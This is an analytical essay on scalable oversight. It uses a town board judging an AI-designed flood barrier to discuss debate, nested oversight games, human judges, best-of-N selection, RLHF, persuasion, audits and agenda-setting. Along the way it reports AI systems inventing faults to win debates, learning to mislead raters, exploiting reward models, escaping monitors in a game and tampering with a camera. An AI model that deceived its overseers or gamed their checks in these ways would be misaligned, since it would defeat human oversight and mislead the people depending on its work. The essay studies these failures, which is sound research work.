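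The researchers got these results only after setting a limit of up to 150 words on the critiques. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The limit stopped this, but it can also keep an honest critic from explaining a complicated fault. The fault in the town's foundations, for example, might take more than 150 words to explain. In related work by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic won by inventing faults.

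Kenton and colleagues also found that an even weaker judge was easier to exploit, and that another round of debate could offset this. Replies may therefore matter more when the critic is trained to win than they did for Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics.

### As the gap grows

Those experiments each involve a fixed gap or a few different ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how success changes as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

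- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the secret killer among them.
- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape from its monitor.

They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player rated *D* points below an opponent should win with probability

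1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

or one game in eleven if *D* is 400. Each model has a general rating, based on how users rank its answers, and separate ratings for how well it plays the Guard and the Houdini in each game. A game may favour the Guard, so a weaker Guard does not always lose.

Engels and colleagues then modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the last Houdini, they estimate that nested oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The rates are lower for stronger Houdinis.

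Suppose that, in an invented game, a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini ten times in eleven, and both roles improve with general ability at the same rate. If the Houdini is 400 points more capable than the Guard, overseeing it in a single step succeeds half the time. Adding an intermediate system splits the gap into two steps of 200 points. Each succeeds about 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed about 58 per cent of the time. Using more than two steps lowers the overall success rate, because every step has to succeed. If the gap is 800 points, the best plan has four steps and succeeds only about a third of the time. American regulators, by comparison, require that the core of a nuclear reactor be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. Unless the Guard's advantage is very large, these low success rates are a problem for the hope that each generation of AI systems can oversee the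 next.

Debate does best because stronger models were better judges but not better at winning debates. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this shows better judgement. The questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. The games are also simpler than real oversight. Many of the hidden functions would be obvious to a human programmer, and stronger models were better at writing ones that worked but not at disguising them. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for any real system, but every step would still need to succeed.

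### People who read a debate

Carro and colleagues tested human judges in a study published in October 2026. They recruited participants online and kept 507 responses across five groups after exclusions. The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology that few laypeople follow closely, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used these answers to balance the groups, so that about half of each group held a false general belief. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. The main debate group then read three rounds of debate between two copies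 of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the specific statements in at most 100 words a turn, and chose again.

Of the 92 people in this group, 41.3 per cent were right before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong. If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 400 times. The published p-value, .028, is higher because Carro and colleagues corrected for the many tests they ran.

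Consultancy did not make judges more accurate. Among 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, a larger rise than in the debate group. A town board that heard only from the barrier's designer might also become much more confident without being better informed.

The size of the gain from debate is uncertain because the debate group started unusually low. About half the participants in the other groups were right at the start, so some of the debate group's rise may be a return to the normal level. The final result was 53 right answers out of 92, and coin tossing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time.

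Two other groups help settle this, because their members read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it. Across all three groups, which had about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. This gain is smaller than the headline figure but clearly better than chance. Debate seems to have helped, although people were still wrong about four times in ten.

Groups voting independently did better than individuals. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate in threes and took the majority answer, which was right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the figure after the debate to 65 per cent. Discussion did not measurably improve the results, so the town's board might do well to record its members' votes before anyone speaks.

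Debate had mixed effects on AI judges, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowering that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. The paper's title could therefore mislead. The human judges improved, but several AI judges were far more accurate than the humans both before and after the debate, probably because their training had already covered the facts.

It is also unclear how far the study's results apply to judges who lack ability rather than information. The participants lacked facts they could have found with a short search, but the researchers told them not to search. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were hard because of their specialist content, that none required long chains of reasoning, and that no experts had verified the statements. The study therefore mostly covers missing information. The board's question about the foundations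 also needs engineering judgement, which a 100-word speech might not convey.

### Does the benefit transfer?

A debate would be much more valuable if it also improved people's judgement on related questions. The board might hear a debate about one pier and then be able to judge the next one alone. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people, who read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. Before the debate, 50.56 per cent were right about the first question. Afterwards, 58.43 per cent were right about the new one. They conclude that the benefit transfers, but the p-value they report for this claim is 1.0.

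That number comes from a test of whether the final accuracy was better than chance, and it does not show that there was no transfer. Coin tossing would produce at least 52 right answers out of 89 about 7 per cent of the time, so the score is weak evidence of an effect. The correction for multiple tests then raised the p-value to its maximum of 1.

Carro and colleagues also base their argument on the two debate groups finishing less than one percentage point apart. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, which includes both full transfer and no transfer.

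The design also had no group that answered the second question without first reading a debate, so people may have done better on it only because it was easier. The improvement came entirely from people who started with a false general belief, and they were still right less than half the time. Those who started with a true one did slightly worse on the second question than on the first. The claim of transfer is therefore unproven. A better test would add a group that reads an unrelated debate, and it would need more people. Even distinguishing 58 per cent from chance, with an 80 per cent chance of success and no correction for other tests, would take about 270 participants.

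### Confirmation bias

In Carro and colleagues' study, the participants did not know which answer the AI system favoured, but the town board knows that the system rates its own barrier as sound. Recchia and colleagues studied judges in the board's position. They told participants that an AI system was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on three questions out of four.

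In the first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55 per cent of the time unassisted and 71 per cent of the time after a conversation with the AI system, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always agreeing with it.

These participants did more than rubber-stamp the system's answers, however. They moved towards its answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. In 72 cases they reached the right answer although the system had first given the wrong one. In 40 of these, they had caught it in a contradiction or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that these tactics would not work on a system that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

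Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. But in an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others in the cases where the system was wrong, which are the cases that matter most for a flood barrier.

The second study gave people far better conditions, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions over several weeks. They saw the AI system's answer and its reasons, then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI system. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions were likely to help, so a better assistant might have helped more.

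Doing research made both groups more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not eliminate this effect. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one true statement in the system's explanation may have gained confidence in its conclusion. Similarly, a board member who checks the barrier's cost estimate and finds it accurate may come to trust the foundations more, though an accurate cost estimate is not evidence that the foundations are sound.

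Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73 per cent of the time. Two of them beat all 106 others. Such a small group proves little, but the result suggests the town should have someone assess the site before reading the system's design.

These participants could look up almost anything, so they mainly lacked expertise. Under those conditions, the extra help produced no measurable benefit. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Carro and colleagues' study is not an exception, because their consultant had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned.

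### Combining people and AI

Developers can divide judging between people and AI systems according to what each does better. Researchers call the result complementarity if the combination outperforms both. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on checking the facts in AI-written answers. They found that combining ratings from people and an AI system according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. For example, developers could accept the AI's rating when it is confident and ask a person about the rest.

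Giving the human raters an AI assistant improved their accuracy further, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability. For the town, this favours an assistant that shows the board the borehole records over one that tells it the foundations are fine. But the records help only board members who can interpret them, so this remedy works better when the board lacks information than when it lacks ability.

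Complementarity also depends on people still being better at something. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. As the capability gap grows, the board moves towards the second case, and its local knowledge will not help it judge whether the foundations will hold.

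### The missing experiment

No study described here combines all the features of the board's situation. Elasky and colleagues varied the judges' ability and gave them everything they needed to see, but the judges were AI models. The people who read Carro and colleagues' debates lacked facts. Recchia and colleagues gave people time and access to information, but did not test a full debate or an independent critique of the system's chosen answer. Saunders and colleagues tested critiques that helped readers who lacked time rather than ability.

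The missing experiment would give human judges all the relevant material and enough time to assess work they could not do themselves. Mathematics would be a good field for this. Researchers could take computer-verified proofs, add a serious error to half of them, and ask people with one, four or ten years of training to judge them. Some judges would work alone, while others would get a defence from the AI that wrote the proof, an independent critique or a debate. Some of the critics would have to be dishonest. The researchers would report separately how often judges accepted sound proofs and how often they accepted faulty ones.

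Such a study would need about 350 verdicts on faulty proofs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of those proofs from 40 to 30 per cent. Comparing judges with different levels of training would show whether help from AI makes up for missing ability or stops working once the judge falls too far behind.

Even this would not cover a comprehension gap, because sandwiching requires a person or tool that can supply the right answer. A computer can do that for a proof that nobody understands, but not for a barrier that no engineer can follow.

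## What selection and persuasion do to a yes-or-no verdict

Most of the experiments with assisted judges used answers that nobody had selected for persuasiveness. A real board may face a design that a system revised after earlier refusals, picked from thousands of drafts, or learned to write from what other boards approved. Any of these can make a "yes" weaker evidence that the design is good, even if the members read just as carefully.

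### What one approval tells

Suppose 10 per cent of designs are flawed, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 designs, she approves 810 sound and 20 flawed ones, so about 2.4 per cent of what she approves is flawed. Her approval multiplies the odds that a design is flawed by *b*/*a*, where *b* is the share of flawed designs she approves and *a* is the share of sound ones. Here the odds fall from 1:9 to 2:81.

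If designers hide flaws so well that she accepts 90 per cent of the flawed designs too, *b*/*a* is 1. The share of flawed designs among those she approves stays at 10 per cent, so the town learns nothing from her approval. Her refusals also lose their value, because the share of flawed designs among those she rejects falls from nearly half in the first case to one in ten.

Approval can even become evidence that a design is flawed. If hiding a flaw makes a design look better than an honest one, and she accepts 95 per cent of flawed designs, the flawed share of approved designs rises to about 10.5 per cent. The town would have trouble noticing from her overall approval rate. It is 83 per cent when her judgement works and 90 per cent when it has stopped working, and a diligent reviewer could have either rate.

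### Trying again

A company can resubmit a flawed barrier after the board refuses it. Suppose the board is equally careful every time and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing the barrier at each attempt, independent of the other attempts. The chance that it refuses the barrier 14 times in a row is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent, so the chance that it passes the barrier at least once in 14 attempts is about 51 per cent.

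If one design in ten is flawed and this board accepts 90 per cent of sound designs at each attempt, about 0.6 per cent of the designs approved in a single round of submissions are flawed. If every company may try up to 14 times, the share of approved designs that are flawed rises to about 5.4 per cent. To keep the total chance of approving a flawed barrier at 5 per cent over 14 attempts, the board's chance of wrongly passing it at each attempt would have to be only about 0.37 per cent.

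Real attempts are rarely independent. A board that noticed shallow foundations in March will probably look for them again in April, which lowers the risk. But a system that learns from refusals can fix only the faults the board complained about and leave those the board missed. The town can at least record every submission and ask what has changed since the last one.

### Picking the best of many drafts

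A system can also make its attempts in private, where the town cannot count them. In best-of-N selection, the system drafts *N* barriers, a judge scores each draft, and the system submits only the highest-scoring one. The judge is often a reward model, which predicts what people will approve.

Let *G* be a draft's true quality and *P* its score, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. If the two follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

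*G* = *ρP* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *Z*,

where *Z* is the part of quality that has nothing to do with the scores. The selection uses only the scores, so it does nothing to improve *Z*, which still averages zero for the winning draft. The winner's expected quality is therefore

*ρ* × E[max *P*],

where E[max *P*] is the expected highest score among the *N* drafts. A perfect judge has a *ρ* of 1, so the gain from an imperfect judge is *ρ* times the gain from a perfect one.

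Among 1,000 drafts, the highest score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If *ρ* is 0.5, the winning draft's true quality averages 1.62 standard deviations above the mean, which is much better than a random draft but only half as far above the mean as its score. A judge with this *ρ* needs nearly 600 drafts to do as well as a perfect judge choosing from 10.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove this result in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* and check it in a simulation published in September 2026. Across 20,000 trials for each setting, the simulated gains stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula. With 4,096 drafts, a judge with a *ρ* of 0.5 achieved 50.2 per cent of a perfect judge's gain.

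The formula worked less well on real tasks. Reddy and Karmakar had a weak judge pick short computer programs by their surface features, then ran them to see how many test cases they passed. When the set of possible programs was small, the judge's choices improved as the number of candidates rose to about 512. With 2,048 candidates, its choices passed only about 10 per cent of the test cases, compared with 83 per cent for programs chosen by running them. When the set was much larger, the weak judge's choices levelled off instead of collapsing, and a stronger judge's choices kept improving up to 4,096 candidates.

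With language models as judges, the formula underestimated the gain from selection. One judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but it achieved 74 per cent of a perfect judge's gain from 32 candidates because it was good at recognising the best ones. That gain depends on how well a judge ranks the top candidates, which an ordinary correlation can fail to show.

Selecting among honest attempts can produce an answer that misleads the judge, even when nobody intends to deceive it. When Reddy and Karmakar told a model to write subtly wrong code, most of the code was correct. But when they searched batches of 32 honest attempts for the one that the judge most overrated, its score exceeded its test result by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. They needed the test results to find these attempts, so the figure shows how much the judge can overrate an honest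 mistake. A system that selected by the judge's scores alone would not always pick the same attempt.

### Rare and enormous errors

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect is mild in the Gaussian case, because more selection always brings some improvement. It is much worse if the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

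Suppose a judge scores most barriers perfectly, but one draft in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a rendering that would make any barrier look magnificent. The trick has nothing to do with quality. It adds a bonus to the score, and the bonuses are so large and so varied that whichever draft has the biggest one wins. The winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above the average draft, is then roughly as follows:

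| Drafts | Perfect judge | Gaussian errors (*ρ* = 0.5) | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The judge who can be tricked is almost perfect when she chooses among 10 drafts. With 10,000, some draft almost certainly contains a trick, and the winner is no better on average than a draft picked at random. A town that tested this judge on a few dozen designs would probably conclude she was excellent.

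Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for a slightly different rule, which accepts any draft whose score passes a threshold. They write the score as *V* + *X*, where *V* is true quality and *X* is an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then as the threshold *t* rises,

E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*].

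The selected drafts end up no better than average because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. But if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected drafts grows without limit.

Selection can also produce a worse result than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and describes a case where large errors tend to go with poor quality, so that the worst option gets the highest score. This could happen in the town if money meant for a design's foundations had been spent on splendid renderings.

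How often judges make such errors is an open question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, not people, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, best-of-N selection avoids the most severe failures because the expected score grows only as a power of log *N*. This slow growth doesn't guarantee that quality rises with the score.

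### Training on approval

Instead of choosing among drafts, developers can train a system to produce work that people approve. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a reward model, so we need to distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether people approve it, and what the reward model predicts.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises the prediction. Human labels are expensive, so a large "gold" model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. As the system pursued a higher predicted score, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection it followed

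*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's original ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance it is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They point out that independent Gaussian noise would only slow the rise, so something else must cause the fall.

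More human judgements help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons people have made and *K* limits how far training may move the system. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, pushing harder brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Ignoring constants, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the possible gain. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, but a model again supplied the preferences. The theory also assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality apart from random noise, so it does not cover the regular errors that worry Yudkowsky.

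Neither study shows that trained systems fool people. The best-known attempt to show this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The models answered questions about long stories and solved programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. People approved 48 per cent of wrong programs, up from 30 per cent, and between 65 and 70 per cent of wrong answers about the stories, up from between 41 and 47 per cent.

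Wen and colleagues report that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests reviewers tried. Invented references work in a similar way. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that someone has to check the references to tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them off after 482. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to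 a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not retest the other two settings or repeat the tests with people.

Wen and colleagues replied that it is realistic for human evaluators to have limited information. This is a weak defence of the study as evidence about ordinary training, since competent developers would give the model the story. But it applies better to the town, whose raters can read every page about the foundations and still not know whether they will hold. The two cases are only partly similar, because Wen and colleagues' model usually couldn't find the right answer either, while the town's AI system might be able to. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and say it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on their users' feedback.

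These results suggest that approval and correctness rise together while raters can see most of what matters, but can diverge otherwise. Debate may delay this, as it did when Kenton and colleagues trained a critic alongside the solver.

### An advocate who never runs out of facts

Besides the effect of training on what an AI system proposes, talking with the system can affect how people receive the proposal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI persuaders with human ones in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

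The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, and could win up to £1,000. After hours of coaching with the AI system that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points, but the increase could not be distinguished from chance.

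The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words a reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

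In a fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and canvassers raised them by 7 pence. When the researchers asked again about the policies, usually ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months. A board that votes on the evening of the presentation would vote before the effects had time to fade like this.

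The study did not measure how well people review work. The policy questions had no agreed correct answers, so a shift in opinion was not necessarily a mistake. Participants were volunteers on a survey site who talked for about 14 minutes, heard only one side and would not have to live with the decision. A board would know it was dealing with an AI system, and could adjourn or call an engineer. But a board member may know even less about foundations than a typical voter knows about policy, and the AI's advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

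Persuasion can make a verdict less reliable even if it works equally well for sound and flawed designs. The reviewer described earlier accepts 90 per cent of sound designs and 20 per cent of flawed ones. If an advocate changes her mind in half the cases where she would have refused, she accepts 95 per cent of sound designs and 60 per cent of flawed ones, and the share of flawed designs among those she approves rises from 2.4 to about 6.6 per cent. Limiting the advocate to a few short messages would reduce this effect.

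### Richer feedback

One remedy is to ask people for more than a yes or no. Wen and colleagues suggest that finer-grained feedback might be harder to exploit, though they didn't test it. The board could score the harbour, the cost and the view separately and require a minimum on each, so that a magnificent rendering couldn't make up for a closed harbour. The separate scores would also show the designers what to change.

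But asking reviewers more questions doesn't help them see a fault they lack the knowledge to recognize. If they score the soundness of each of 20 piers, they may produce 20 guesses that all depend on how convincing the drawings look. A system trained on those scores would learn to make its drawings look convincing.

### Hidden audits

The town could also send some approved designs for a slow, expert inspection without announcing which. Suppose inspectors audit one design in ten and find a serious fault, if there is one, 80 per cent of the time. Each flawed design then has only an 8 per cent chance of being caught. If a system gets 30 flawed designs approved in different towns, the chance that the audits catch at least one is about 92 per cent. Audits at this rate would be enough to expose a system that repeatedly gets flawed designs approved, but they would give any one town little protection.

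Reddy and Karmakar's experiments suggest focusing audits on the work the judge rates highest, because selection concentrates its worst mistakes there. In their larger set of artificial programs, checking 300 of a judge's own choices improved the judge more than checking 3,000 random programs. The advantage did not appear on real code, where the judge was so weak that even its top choices were uninformative.

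An audit, like a detector of bad thoughts, loses value if developers keep training new models until one passes. The auditors must also be able to find the fault. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a model it trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The model withstood black-box red-teaming, in which testers probe a model's answers but cannot look inside it.

### Training for legibility

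Developers can also reward work for being easy to check. Reddy and Karmakar cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a system to convince a weaker verifier while also training the verifier against it. People found the resulting reasoning easier to check. Unlike in ordinary approval training, the verifier keeps learning, so a trick that once fooled it may stop working.

Legibility would help an overseer who is short of time or faces needlessly obscure work. The models Wen and colleagues trained wrote programs with fewer named parts and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on a handful of tests. Chandna and colleagues suspect that a tight length limit encouraged the models to write this way. If so, developers could fix part of the problem by raising the limit.

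The drawback is that some good work may not fit a checkable format, which Reddy and Karmakar call the legibility tax. A barrier that engineers can understand may cost more or perform worse than one they can't. The system may also learn only to sound clear. A short, orderly argument about firm clay is useless if the clay isn't there, so the verifier needs a way to tell which clear arguments are false.

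### Letting results settle the score

The most ambitious reply is to replace approval with actual outcomes. Reddy and Karmakar propose that a system state its reasoning as predictions with probabilities. A model immediately estimates how good the predictions are, and later results correct the model, a process they call settlement.

In one of their training experiments, a fixed reward model's scores kept rising while performance on real tests fell by 90 per cent. When they updated the reward model with test results for 10 per cent of the work, final performance was six times as high as with the fixed one. Showing a language-model judge its past mistakes, however, made its scores less accurate. The judge had been too harsh on most work, so raising all its scores to correct the average error made them more accurate overall, but it also made the judge overrate the most misleading programs even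 more.

A developer can only reward what somebody records, and a system can game the record, so Reddy and Karmakar's claim that reality cannot be gamed, only predicted, is too strong. In their experiments, "reality" was a set of software tests, and the programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed the reviewers' tests while failing others. The system in the vault example tampered with the camera. Rewarding later results also gives a system a reason to influence them, which is why MONA keeps them out of the reward for each step.

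Results must also arrive in time to correct the judge. Tide forecasts can be checked within a day, but weak foundations might take ten years to fail. By then, developers could have trained many newer systems on the board's original approval.

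## Who writes the proposals?

Reviewers who judge every barrier correctly still have little control if somebody else decides which barriers they see. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider pictured the people as a sovereign who can answer only yes or no, and only when somebody asks. In a later address, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), he called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" because whoever defines the alternatives also chooses which conflicts a community will have. He pointed out that Americans held more elections than the rest of the world combined, yet could not vote on millions of issues. If the town board has to choose between two barriers, its members will argue about gates and walls, and nobody will vote on moving the lowest streets uphill.

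The journalist Walter Lippmann expected even less of the public. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that outsiders cannot master the substance of most problems. They can only side with or against the people who act, using rough signs such as whether those people will submit to open inquiry. The sociologist Max Weber compared a minister facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and noted that officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. He wanted parliaments to have the power to investigate these officials.

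A board that oversees an AI designer has two problems, since the system knows more than the board and also writes the proposals. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much power comes from writing the proposals, even when the writer knows no more than the people who approve them.

### The setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed an "agenda setter", a committee or department that alone can propose a budget, which voters then accept or reject. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a reversion point, such as zero or last year's budget, which the law has fixed and the setter cannot change. In their model, the voters know exactly what they are voting on, and the setter knows what the voters want.

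Suppose the board would ideally spend 100 million on flood defences, and dislikes spending too much as strongly as spending too little. If it rejects the proposal, the town spends 40 million on patching the old sea wall. The setter wants to spend as much as possible. A refusal would leave the board 60 million below its ideal, so it will accept anything up to 60 million above it, and the setter asks for 160 million. If the reversion point is 90 million instead, the setter can get only 110 million. In general, if the board's ideal is *m* and the reversion point *r* is below it, the setter obtains

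*m* + (*m* − *r*) = 2*m* − *r*.

Each extra million in the fallback budget lowers the approved budget by a million. Once the fallback reaches the board's ideal, the setter cannot get any increase approved.

The members of this board understood the proposal, compared it with the alternative and voted for what they preferred. An honest critic or a well-run debate would not have lowered the 160 million, because the members had made no mistake.

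In an example from Romer and Rosenthal, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a replacement so expensive that they would all have preferred a cheaper one. But if a new bridge is worth building, its best size under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't depend on the condition of the old one.

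The setter doesn't have to be greedy or dishonest. Romer and Rosenthal mention school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that their service matters a great deal to the community. The setter also doesn't have to want unlimited spending. A setter whose ideal budget is 130 million gets that amount when the fallback is 40 million, and 110 million when the fallback is 90 million.

The model also implies that requiring a mandate to be renewed periodically can strengthen whoever holds it. In the 1970s, the US Congress was considering a bill to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, because legislators would accept a large budget for a valued programme to avoid losing it. Similarly, the town's charter might require the board to renew an AI system's control of the flood gates every five years.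 If nobody else could operate the gates, the board would have to renew on almost any terms.

### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above an amount set by law. That amount was roughly a base related to the district's spending in 1916, raised by 6 per cent a year. By 1978, a base of $10,000 would have grown to about $370,000, while a base of zero would still be zero. Districts therefore had very different fallbacks for reasons that had little to do with their current schools. If the setter model is right, districts with lower fallbacks should have higher budgets. If budgets follow the wishes of the middle voter, the fallback should make no difference.

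The state later changed the rule, allowing a better test. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared the years before 1987, when the fallback was often zero or very low, with 1987 to 1990, when a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. They found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

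This evidence is useful because the change in the law altered the fallback directly. But it comes from one state and one kind of budget, and two of the three researchers had devised the model. One of them, Rosenthal (1990), had earlier acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". A school budget fits that structure unusually well because it is a single number that every voter can read.

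A fallback based on last year's budget could also keep spending higher than the board wants. If the setter has already obtained 160 million for flood defences, next year's fallback is 160 million too. The board would rather return to 100 million, but the setter has no reason to propose a cut, and if the board rejects an increase, spending stays at 160 million. The town would do better to base its fallback on an independent estimate.

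### One proposal after another

A flood plan involves more than its budget, and a proposer can usually return with another plan after a vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) analysed a setter who makes a series of proposals. Voters compare each proposal with the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The default after the last round takes effect. Voters foresee how each vote will affect later ones, and the setter cannot commit to future proposals.

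One might expect such voters to be hard to manipulate. But Ali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the setter always obtains her favourite outcome, whatever the original default. One of their examples, adapted to the town, has four plans. The setter likes the large barrier best, then the small barrier, then dykes, then the old wall, which is the default. The seven board members rank the plans as follows:

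| Members | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Old wall | Large barrier | Small barrier | Dykes |
| Two | Small barrier | Dykes | Old wall | Large barrier |
| Two | Dykes | Old wall | Large barrier | Small barrier |

All seven members prefer the old wall to the large barrier, yet a setter with three rounds can get the large barrier by proposing the dykes first, then the small barrier, then the large one. If members looked only at the plans in front of them, the dykes would beat the old wall by four votes to three, the small barrier would beat the dykes, and the large barrier would beat the small one, the last two by five to two.

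Members who look ahead reach the same result. If they reject the dykes in the first round, the setter still has two rounds left, enough to get the small barrier. If they accept the dykes, she will get the large barrier. The first vote is therefore a choice between the two barriers, and five members prefer the large one. All seven would be better off if they could agree to reject everything, but the agreement would fail in the last round because four of them prefer dykes to the old wall.

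The result depends on several conditions:

- The choice must be "manipulable". For every plan except the setter's favourite, there must be another that both she and a majority prefer.
- There must be enough rounds. With a limited list of plans and no ties in anyone's ranking, one round fewer than the number of plans is enough.
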